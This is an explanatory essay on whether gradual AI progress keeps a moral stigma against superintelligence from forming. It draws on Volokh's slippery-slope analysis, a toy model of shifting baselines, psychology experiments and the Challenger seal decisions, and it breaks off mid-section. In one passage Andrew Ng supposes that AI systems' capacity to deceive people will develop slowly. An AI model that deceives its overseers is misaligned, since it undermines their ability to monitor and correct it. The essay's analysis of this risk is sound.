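# Whether gradual AI progress prevents a stigma from forming against it

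## The argument that small steps never look like a transgression

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is openly trying to build it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that OpenAI is a superintelligence research company before anything else. Other people want governments to forbid the attempt. About 68,000 people had signed a Statement on Superintelligence by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI. They asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, a former British Defence Secretary who long thought nuclear war the gravest threat to humanity now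 ranks superintelligence beside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which each party promises not to develop superintelligence by any means.

Laws of this kind are easier to pass and keep when people already find the forbidden act shameful. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), an essay written for a forecasting contest, goes further, arguing that worldwide regulation of AI is probably impossible without worldwide moral stigma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person.) The prospects for such laws therefore depend a good deal on whether building superintelligence could become as discredited as using nuclear weapons.

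According to one argument, gradual progress prevents a stigma from forming because people get used to each small improvement in AI before the next one arrives, so at no point has anyone plainly done something forbidden.

*Stigma* is shared disapproval that marks an act and the people who do it as discredited. It goes beyond worry about the act's effects. A mother may fear that AI will take her job, for example, and still be proud when her son joins an AI company. Under the stigma that *A moral backlash* describes, the public would regard AI research as evil and the researchers as tainted, and investors, suppliers and landlords would avoid them for fear of being tainted too.

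A *taboo* is a prohibition so widely held that people hardly consider breaking it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the standard study of the nuclear case, Tannenwald (2005) describes a taboo as an especially forceful norm that protects people from something they see as dangerous. For her, the nuclear taboo is what people believe about using nuclear weapons, rather than the fact that no state has used one since 1945.

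A *baseline* is the standard against which people compare a new act. It can move with recent practice, as when a driver judges her speed by the surrounding traffic, or stay fixed, as when she judges it by the posted limit.

### The premises and their sources

The argument runs as follows.

1. Stigma needs a recognisable violation, an act that observers can pick out and agree is a breach.
2. Observers judge whether something is a violation by comparing it with accepted practice.
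3. Each advance in AI exceeds accepted practice only slightly.
4. After each advance, accepted practice moves up to the new level.
5. Therefore no advance ever registers as a violation, and stigma has nothing to attach to.

No single author has put it in this form. The parts come from different writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

The idea that a stigma needs a recognisable violation comes from the comparison with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" norm because a state has either used a nuclear weapon or it has not, and once it has, everyone is in a new world. Building superintelligence involves no single moment when a line is clearly crossed. *From Slaves to Synths* makes a similar point about law, which cannot easily define the threshold at which a machine becomes like a human mind.

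*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* supports the idea that people judge proposals against accepted practice. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its example is a chief executive who proposes building nuclear power stations without following safety standards, which is so far outside the range of acceptable actions that merely suggesting it puts the executive's reputation at risk. The argument about AI also depends on a proposal slightly beyond what everyone already does posing very little risk to the reputation of the person who makes it.

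The argument is that each advance is small and that people come to accept more with each one. OpenAI makes the first point most plainly. The company used to picture AGI as a sudden moment, but in March 2025 its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing ..." Altman makes the second point. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he observed, giving the example that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and very soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

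The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. The argument about AI is harder to escape because the standard for judging each step also shifts. But its conclusion is only about what observers notice. Many unremarkable steps can still add up to something the same observers would have condemned if asked in advance.

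The demand for a recognisable violation is also easier to meet than it looks, because a violation does not have to be an advance in capability. *A moral backlash* lists other triggers: mass unemployment among lawyers and accountants, AI-made pornography of real people, and a massacre with hacked drones. Disgust at how AI is used could spread to the people who build it. People can also create a bright line where the technology itself has none. American leaders in the 1950s expected the bomb to become just another weapon, but Tannenwald insists that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons "did not always exist but had to be created".

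### Normalization and salami tactics

Two mechanisms can make a large change pass without protest, and discussions of AI often run them together.

In incremental normalization, observers come to accept each small step and judge the next one against it. This can happen without anyone intending it. The people taking the steps may shift their standards too, as the engineers did in Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle launches, the source of the phrase "normalization of deviance".

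Salami tactics require someone who deliberately divides a change into steps too small to provoke the response that the whole change would. Barbara Fass, mayor of Stockton, California, came close to describing this method in a 1991 television interview about her city's ban on assault rifles. She said that gun control had to go one step at a time, and that the gun lobby worried people would wake up to find it had gone further than the national consensus.

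AI companies have thought about how people get used to change, but this does not show that they practise salami tactics, which require an actor to choose the size of each step in order to avoid a reaction. OpenAI says it releases its systems in stages partly to "give society time to adapt". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, interprets Altman's essay as an effort to make radical change feel digestible by presenting it as incremental. But the size of each step in AI also depends on research results, computing power and what competitors have just released, and a company that reassures the public about a pace it does not control is doing public relations rather than practising salami tactics.

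Anyone who wants a stigma to form has to respond differently to normalization and deliberate slicing. A written standard may be enough against normalization, since observers can use it to remember where they started. A deliberate slicer reads the same standard and stops just short of violating it, or argues over its wording. But slicing can be exposed because, unlike normalization, it involves a plan. A leaked plan to keep every step below the level of public notice would itself be a recognisable violation, even if no single step was.

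### Volokh on small changes

The most careful general account of how observers let small changes through is by Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, who published it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2003. He later reprinted its core on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*. He begins with the frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a pan that heats slowly, though he says he has not checked this and does not intend to. He calls the human version small change tolerance, meaning that people pay little attention to a move from position 0 to A, or from A to B, although they would have paid attention to a move from 0 all the way to E.

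Volokh breaks the tendency into parts, none of which requires people to be stupid. People have limited time for public questions and would rather spend it on a few big changes than on many small ones, which he calls "small change apathy". When a matter seems minor, they let politicians, newspapers or interest groups decide it for them because they reasonably think little is at stake, which he calls "small change deference". Journalists show "subsequent step apathy" because they like novelty and have trouble interesting an editor in the sixth or seventh step of a sequence. Volokh also mentions that people want to avoid looking petty, since someone who fights a trivial measure as if liberty depended on it looks like an extremist to others.

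The same argument applies easily to AI. A slightly better model is a minor news story, and voters who never used the last one will defer to experts on the new one. Those experts often work for the company that built it. But Volokh points out that deference favours whatever elite institutions favour, so if those institutions turned against frontier AI, small restrictions would pass with just as little notice.

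His account also exposes a gap in the five-step argument. Volokh distinguishes small change tolerance, in which people pay no attention to a change, from an attitude-altering slippery slope, in which they do pay attention and change their minds, for instance because they take the existence of a practice as a sign that it is all right. He cites an experiment in which shoppers split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive third model, the mid-priced camera went from being the more expensive option to the moderate one, and people preferred it to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

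Inattention can explain why nobody objects to a small advance, but not why people come to accept more than they used to. People who simply haven't paid attention still have their old standard, and they may be appalled at how far things have gone if something makes them look. For the argument to work over the long run, attitudes have to shift too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thinks that attitudes toward AI largely have not shifted. Altman wrote that most people are by now "pretty used to" today's systems, and Mowshowitz replied that they are used to them mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore them.

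Volokh himself claims only that a series of small changes will meet less total opposition than one large change in some situations and more in others. If voters hate any tax rise at all, one fight over raising a tax from 20% to 40% may be easier to win than ten fights over two points each. Similarly, the press in the United States may heavily cover even a minor change to abortion law. Some people also resist small steps because they fear these will lead to larger ones. If AI became that kind of issue, gradual progress would give opponents more occasions to protest.

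### A numerical illustration

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on how fast the baseline moves. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured AI capability or public tolerance on such a scale.

Let capability and the observers' baseline both start at 0. In each period capability rises by 2. Observers then compare it with their baseline and react if the gap is greater than 10. Afterwards the baseline moves up and closes half the gap. If G is the gap at the moment of comparison, half of it survives into the next period and the new step comes on top:

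next G = G/2 + 2

The gap goes 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and settles at 4, the value that the formula leaves unchanged. It never gets large enough for observers to react, even though capability reaches 100 after fifty periods and they would have revolted at a single leap from 0 to 11.

Three changes to the set-up produce a reaction. The table shows the gap in each period. The jump comes in the second column of its row, after the gap has settled.

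| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 2, moving baseline | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Steps of 2, fixed baseline | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | **12** |
| Extra jump of 7, moving baseline | 4 | **11** | 7.5 | 5.75 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Doubling steps, moving baseline | 2 | 5 | **10.5** | **21.25** | **42.6** | **85.3** |

If people measure change from a fixed baseline, they react at the sixth step, which is no bigger than the five before it but takes the total past 10. The first counterargument is that people or states may have a cumulative threshold, an amount of total change at which they react however small the last step was. Reacting to the total requires somebody to remember the starting point, which is why opponents of superintelligence put so much effort into written definitions and stated limits, including red lines for AI systems that do AI research.

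A jump is a single change large enough to stand out against the recent trend. In the third row, capability rises by 9 instead of 2, and the gap reaches 11. One period later the gap is back to 7.5, below the level at which people react, even though capability has kept rising. So a jump can provoke a response even from people whose standards drift, but the response has little time to achieve anything lasting. If someone turns it into a law or treaty while the gap is wide, that sets a fixed baseline. Otherwise people come to see the new level as normal, as they did with the earlier ones.

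In the bottom row, steps double each period (2, 4, 8), and the gap passes 10 at the third step and keeps growing. A fixed baseline would also have produced a reaction at the third step, so the drift of standards does not delay the reaction here. When steps are constant, the gap settles at the size of the step divided by the share of the gap that the baseline closes each period. People therefore stay calm only if steps remain small relative to how fast the baseline adjusts.

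Altman's essay is open to this objection. He expects progress to keep accelerating and people to keep adapting to almost anything, since exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". But a smooth curve can still rise by more each year than in all the years before. His optimism depends on people adapting faster as progress accelerates. He points to how people changed jobs after the industrial revolution, but that took generations.

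Gradual technical progress may also look sudden to observers. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, explained how in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a 2024 letter that draws on work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Suppose a model must get ten separate digits right for its answer to count. At 80% accuracy per digit, it succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). At 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time, so a modest improvement in the underlying skill makes it succeed more than five times as often. Ng noted that public perception can also shift suddenly for social reasons, and that the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public after years of gradual improvement.

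### The case that gradual release lets society learn

The drifting baseline, treated so far as a kind of failure, may instead reflect learning. People who feared a technology, lived with it for a year and saw no disaster ought to fear it less.

Ng takes this view. After his two small children giggled and whispered loudly while trying to mislead him at hide-and-seek, he wrote that people's ability to deceive develops slowly and that AI's will too. He is confident that there will be plenty of time to spot trouble in advance, as long as developers monitor their systems and deliberately attack them to find weaknesses.

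OpenAI turns the same idea into a policy it calls iterative deployment. The company reasons that if progress came in one discontinuous leap, developers could only rehearse for the leap and treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. On its view, if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from real use of the current one, so release helps safety. OpenAI repeated the point in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, writing that its experience with a long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Altman adds that society is resilient, creative and quick to adapt.

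This is a serious position with much support in ordinary life. People were right to stop worrying about many technologies that once alarmed them. Whether they would be right about AI depends on how much the behaviour of one system reveals about the next. Suppose, in the arithmetic above, that serious harm begins only at a capability of 40. After nineteen harmless periods, the gap between capability and baseline in the twentieth is still about 4, and everyone's experience wrongly leads them to expect no serious harm. OpenAI concedes part of this. It describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones and accepts that the risks of some future model may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits.

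Critics have questioned this point. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He added that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a great deal from their predecessors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes the race to superintelligence, asked in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* what the company meant by "continuous". The question is fair, because the word covers both the steady climb in the table's top row and the doubling in its bottom row, and only the steady climb leaves much time to learn.

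Volokh remarked that what some call learning others will call desensitization, and he warned against relying on evaluations by people who want a policy to succeed. OpenAI's treatment of its own history illustrates the risk. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by later standards, for fear of misuse. By 2025 it was attributing that decision to an older view that AI would advance in sudden leaps. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected that GPT-2 had gone out in stages, with lessons shared at each one, and that nobody had based the caution on that view. Nolan reports that Brundage was more troubled by the burden of proof he saw the company setting up, under which it would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act and would "otherwise, just keep shipping". A baseline that rises because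 nobody has yet proved a catastrophe, rather than because tests came out well, reflects very little evidence.

### Waiting for an alarm

Even if the warning signs are visible in good time, as optimists expect, somebody still has to act on them. Critics of the AI companies complain that researchers and officials keep waiting for a point at which everyone will say "that's too much", and that this point keeps receding as each new ability becomes ordinary.

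The classic statement of why it might never arrive is "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. He opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three failed to report the smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explains that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others look worried, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. Smoke under the door is better evidence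 of fire than an alarm is, but it doesn't remove the embarrassment of leaving.

He argued that the signs of AGI would only ever be ambiguous, like smoke. Every achievement is open to dispute, partly because people learn two things from it. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned both that machines had improved and that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence. Baselines therefore have a further reason to move, even without laziness or manipulation, because people think less of a task once a machine has succeeded at it.

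Events since 2017 have mostly supported him on this narrow point. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of them, but this did not lead to general agreement that AGI was imminent. In July 2026 Altman announced that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the technology analyst Brian Jackson promptly disagreed, and suggests that the episode shows how hard a real singularity might be to recognise.

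Yudkowsky, however, was asking when people would agree that AGI was near enough to start work on making it safe, not whether they would stigmatise it. People can condemn an attempt to build AGI as reckless without knowing whether it will succeed in two years or in twenty. The smoke experiment is also evidence against reading silence as acceptance. Most of the students who sat still would have reported the smoke had they been alone, so they had not come to think of it as normal. If the public is calm about AI for the same reason, people's private standards may have changed little even though their behaviour has. In that case, learning that others share their disapproval would be enough for people to voice it, without any new leap in AI capability.

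## Experiments on whether people object less to gradual change

The argument assumes that people who would object to a large change don't object when it comes in small steps. Psychologists have tested this claim about perception with jars of pennies and coloured dots, and climate researchers have tested a similar one with two billion tweets. None of this research was about AI, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

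### False estimates and small misdeeds

The most direct test is Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), though Bazerman no longer believes the result. In it, 76 people, mostly students, played the role of an auditor who earns money by approving a client's accounts. They saw photographs of a jar of pennies, along with an estimate of how much money it held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. Approval earned them 4% of the estimate, but a computer checked one time in ten and charged them $5 if they had approved a bad one. Approving a $14 estimate for a jar holding $10 therefore earned 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents, so even participants who knew the estimate was wrong had a slight financial reason to sign.

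The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Both groups then saw identical estimates for six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group approved 24%.

Three more experiments tested possible reasons for the gap between the groups. In one, 74 participants stopped approving after round 12 and made their own estimates of the jar's contents, with pay based on accuracy. Those who had watched the gradual inflation guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. Many in the gradual group had just approved figures about four dollars too high, yet their own guesses were only about a dollar off. In Volokh's terms, this would be mostly tolerance, with a little change of mind. The gap also remained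 when the experimenters removed the reward for approving (31% against 16%) and when they paid people a dollar for each correct verdict (19% against 3%).

There is reason to doubt these numbers, which would otherwise support the argument well. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and had not confirmed the original result. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data himself. Another researcher, Ziani, repeated a study from a different paper by Gino, published in 2014. In *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025), she describes failing to get the same result and finding serious anomalies when she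 compared her data with the original.

The failed replication makes the 52% and 24% figures unreliable, which removes the most direct evidence for the argument. A single failed replication does not prove that people notice slow erosion as readily as a sudden change.

Other psychologists have studied people's own misconduct. In *The slippery slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) ran four studies that gave participants repeated chances to cheat. By the researchers' account, quoted in Big Think, half of the participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30% cheated for $2.50. The researchers explain in UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* that people tell themselves that nobody got hurt or that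 everyone does it, and then feel fine about doing something slightly worse. Getting participants to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat could prevent it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

The two groups in that comparison differed in more than the size of their steps, since many in the gradual group had already practised cheating. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes four experiments from which other researchers concluded the reverse, that people become corrupt abruptly rather than gradually. Some people also respond to a lapse by doing a good deed to make up for it, which is one reason the Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* describes the evidence as mixed.

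Even if the slide is real, it concerns the people who take the steps themselves. An engineer who has helped release nine slightly riskier AI models is in the position of Welsh's participants, while a newspaper reader is in the position of the auditor with the jar. Insiders matter to a stigma because they often see a breach first and can report it. But a stigma depends mostly on outsiders, and these experiments provide no evidence about them.

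### How quickly the unusual stops being remarkable

In a laboratory, people have less than an hour to get used to something. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how a whole population gets used to a change over years. They collected all 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016 that were tagged with a location in the continental United States, and counted those containing words about the weather.

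For each county and each week of the year, the researchers calculated how far the temperature departed from its 1981–1990 average, both currently and in each of the previous fifteen years. Because some places had warmed considerably since the 1980s while others had cooled in certain seasons, they could compare places with similar current weather but different recent histories. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

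Unusual cold in a cold season made people tweet about the weather. If the same week had also been unusually cold between two and eight years earlier, they tweeted about it less. After more than five years of such cold in a row, the extra tweets had disappeared. Past cold was cancelling the effect of present cold, and the researchers inferred that the years in which this happened were the ones people were using as their standard of normal. They wrote that standard as a weighted average:

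baseline = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

T₂ is the temperature two years ago, T₃ the temperature three years ago, and so on. Each weight is that year's share of the total cancelling effect, so the weights add up to one. Temperatures from two to four years ago had the largest weights.

A baseline like this hides a steady trend, as the moving baseline did in the earlier arithmetic about AI. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05 degrees a year and all seven years count equally. The baseline then lags the current year by five years on average, so the current year is a quarter of a degree warmer than the baseline. Eighty years later, total warming has reached four degrees, but the gap is the same. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to forty climate simulations of a century with high emissions, about a quarter of the years were cooler than people would have learned to expect.

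The researchers tested whether people had stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it, for instance by buying better coats. They scored the emotional tone of tweets that did not mention the weather. The tone was more negative during unusual cold in cold seasons and during humid heat, and it remained so after five to ten years of the same conditions, so the weather was still lowering people's mood.

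The argument that gradual progress prevents a stigma against AI depends on silence being a sign of acceptance. If people stop mentioning a change because it no longer bothers them, there is little displeasure from which a stigma could form. But if they stop because it is no longer news, their silence does not mean acceptance, just as it did not for the students in the smoke-filled room. The displeasure is still there, and a campaigner only has to get people talking about the change again.

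AI may not cause the same lasting discomfort, however. Heat makes people uncomfortable whatever weather they expected, but a more capable AI model doesn't have this effect on people who never use it. Displeasure with AI is therefore likely to last only among people who feel its consequences, such as workers who have lost the part of their job they enjoyed to a machine. A bad mood also differs from a moral judgement, since people can dislike cold weather without thinking it is morally wrong.

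Moore and colleagues were cautious about what their result meant for politics. In a simple first test, they found that belief in climate change was linked to recent temperatures measured against the moving baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s. The baseline may therefore affect opinions as well as conversation, though they called for further work on this. They studied only average temperatures, and thought people might find it harder to get used to storms, wildfires and floods.

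### The same trend as a yes-or-no fact

The way a slow change is presented may affect how easily people notice it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 Americans about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters where people skate on the lake. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers built the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

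People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The first group even thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The difference also appeared with records from five real lakes, and when the researchers added a trend line to the temperatures to make the rise obvious.

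Part of the reason was that the lake record made people more likely to see a sudden shift that wasn't there. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues showed 392 people data that changed at a constant rate and asked whether it contained a point that departed markedly from the usual pattern. Of those shown the lake record, 73% said it did, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. In both groups, people who saw a sudden shift rated the impact of climate change higher.

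To explain the illusion, Liu and colleagues built a statistical model of an ideal observer looking for a single point of change. Temperatures vary from year to year, so the observer can attribute a few warmer winters to ordinary variation. A lake record shows only whether the lake froze each winter. When a long run of frozen winters is followed by a mixture and then by mostly open water, the best guess is often that something changed at a particular date. When the researchers made the model assume that temperatures vary much less than they do, it found sharper breaks in the temperature record too.

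Emotion might also explain the effect, since a lake without ice means no skating. The researchers tested this by relabelling the yes-or-no graph "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". These more neutral labels weakened the effect when the trend was unclear but made little difference when it was clear.

Reports of AI progress often resemble the temperature graph. If a company announces that its new model scores 66% on a test where the previous one scored 61%, a reader can easily put the five points down to chance or to the choice of test. A journalist could instead report whether an AI system can run a firm's payroll for a month without anyone correcting it. If Liu's result carries over, readers who learn that AI couldn't do this before and now can will think that more has changed, even if the underlying skill improved at the same steady rate.

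AI has passed many yes-or-no milestones, such as winning at Go, without causing much lasting alarm. But a machine's first win over the Go champion happens only once, while the question of whether the lake froze comes up again every winter. A closer equivalent would be a question asked about every new model, such as whether outside testers managed to get instructions for a weapon out of it, with all the answers listed in order.

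The effect on ratings in the main experiment was less than one point out of ten, and nobody knows whether it lasts. Participants saw eighty years of change in a study that took about two minutes, whereas people normally experience it one winter at a time. Both graphs also showed the 1940s, which gave participants a fixed starting point that people outside a laboratory usually lack.

Participants were also reacting to a jump that had not happened. Liu and colleagues recommend showing the yes-or-no record beside the continuous one where possible. The danger of misleading people is greater with AI, because whoever writes the report chooses what counts as being able to do a job, whereas a lake freezing is a physical event.

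### When bad examples become rarer or more common

People's standards sometimes become stricter over time. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For half the students, that share then fell to about 4%, and they began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. One of these was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. Students who saw the same mixture throughout were as tolerant at the end as at the beginning.

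The same pattern appeared with faces and coloured dots. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening, and as blue dots became rare, they began to see purple ones as blue. Participants still showed the effect when they were told in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were instructed to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent.

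This does not contradict the argument about AI, because the students condemned milder things as the bad examples became rarer, while powerful AI systems are becoming more common. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of an increase only once, with 22 students and the dots. When they raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, the students became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. If the same process applied to AI, people would come to reserve the word "dangerous" for stronger and stronger systems as more capable ones became common.

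Levari's work suggests that people object less to something as it becomes more common. The evidence is thin, because the researchers never raised the share of unethical proposals, and people who get used to blue dots will not necessarily get used to cruelty.

Another dot experiment suggests that gradualness may matter less than the argument assumes. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, in stages for some of the 37 students and all at once for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they widened their idea of blue. The students in the sudden condition had plenty of time to adjust, because they looked at 600 more dots after the change, so the experiment does not rule out a strong reaction at the moment of the change. But if judgements of AI work in the same way, standards would drift after a sudden advance as well as during gradual progress, as they did in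 the earlier arithmetic.

AI also differs from the dots because its extremes keep moving. The bluest dot was no bluer at the end of the experiment than at the start, whereas each generation of AI includes systems more powerful than any before. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) discuss range–frequency theory, which covers changes both in how common examples are and in how extreme they get. According to the theory, people judge something partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest examples they have met, and partly by how it ranks among the others. They report that Levari later tested the role of the range by stretching it at the rare end so that borderline items kept the same relative position, and that the concept then widened less or not at all.

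Suppose AI systems so far range from 0 to 60 on some scale of capability. A system at 50 is five-sixths of the way up, and people find it alarming. Once newer systems reach 100, the one at 50 is only halfway up and ranks below many of them, so it looks ordinary although it has not changed.

The newest system, however, is always at the top of the range. If the theory holds for AI, people should keep finding the most powerful system extreme, even as they relax about the one that alarmed them two years earlier. This differs somewhat from what the argument about small steps predicts, because people could stay uneasy about whichever system is most powerful. But that unease would never settle on a level of capability that a law could forbid.

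Existing beliefs can also override the effect of how common something is. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which the share of thin and heavy bodies affected how people judged women's size but not men's, in line with media stereotypes. People who already think building superintelligence is wrong may therefore get used to it less easily than people with no opinion.

Levari's original finding, in which standards tighten, would apply to AI wherever bad examples really were becoming rarer. That includes faults that companies have mostly fixed. If chatbots almost never insult their users, a mildly rude reply may cause a scandal while a large gain in capability draws no comment. The finding would also apply if a ban on building superintelligence worked. Once hardly anyone was trying to build it, people might start to condemn projects well short of it, and the ban would become stricter even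 though nobody had rewritten it.

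## The Challenger launches and the normalization of deviance

The people in those experiments were judging dots, pennies and the weather, and little depended on their answers. Engineers at NASA and one of its contractors had to judge whether the space shuttle was safe to fly. Over five years they accepted more and more damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, until a seal failed on Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

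The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nearly ten years studying the decisions that led to the launch. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, popularised the term *normalization of deviance*, which describes how an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard. Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, so the case shows in unusual detail how a baseline moves.

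### The seals and the standard

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, pressure pushed the primary ring into the gap and closed it. The secondary ring was a backup, and a layer of putty kept the burning gas away from both.

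The design allowed for no damage to the rings. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, led by former attorney general William Rogers, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas even to touch them. A 1977 NASA rule also required most of the shuttle's systems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after any one failure.

The joints conflicted with that rule early. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Engineers at Marshall warned that the secondary ring could then lose contact with the metal and stop working as a backup. Marshall's managers accepted the warning in 1982 and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Since the joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, a NASA official signed a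 waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight.

### Damage from 1981 to 1985

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. It eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on the primary ring of a joint between segments. Nobody raised it at the formal review before the next flight. Engineers blamed holes in the putty and changed how they applied it, and the next flight showed no erosion. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, identifies this first acceptance of damage as the critical decision because the later ones built on it.

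In February 1984, erosion appeared in two joints on the same flight. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode an O-ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and a ring missing 95 thousandths had held in the laboratory. With that margin of about 5%, NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". It now tolerated up to 90 thousandths of an inch of erosion, having once tolerated none.

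Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to test the seal. They had raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty could not hide a leak. But the higher pressure left holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As the pressure increased, the share of flights with ring problems in the joints at the boosters' nozzles rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the commission that they had known about the connection.

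The January 1985 launch was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past primary rings in both boosters and for the first time left heat marks on a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal". Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the time the 18-page analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it had been cut to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

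That June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had eroded by 171 thousandths of an inch, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded too, but it held. Marshall reacted to this jump by placing a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which meant that nobody could approve a flight without first resolving the problem or justifying an exception.

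The reaction didn't last. A week after the inspection, engineers told NASA's top-level review that the old pressure check had missed a ring that was faulty from the start, and that the stronger check would catch such rings in future. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then waived the constraint for each of the six flights before the disaster. He later agreed when a commission member suggested that NASA had raised its limits as the damage got worse.

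### How deviance becomes normal

Vaughan found the same sequence of decisions before launch after launch. In outline, it ran as follows.

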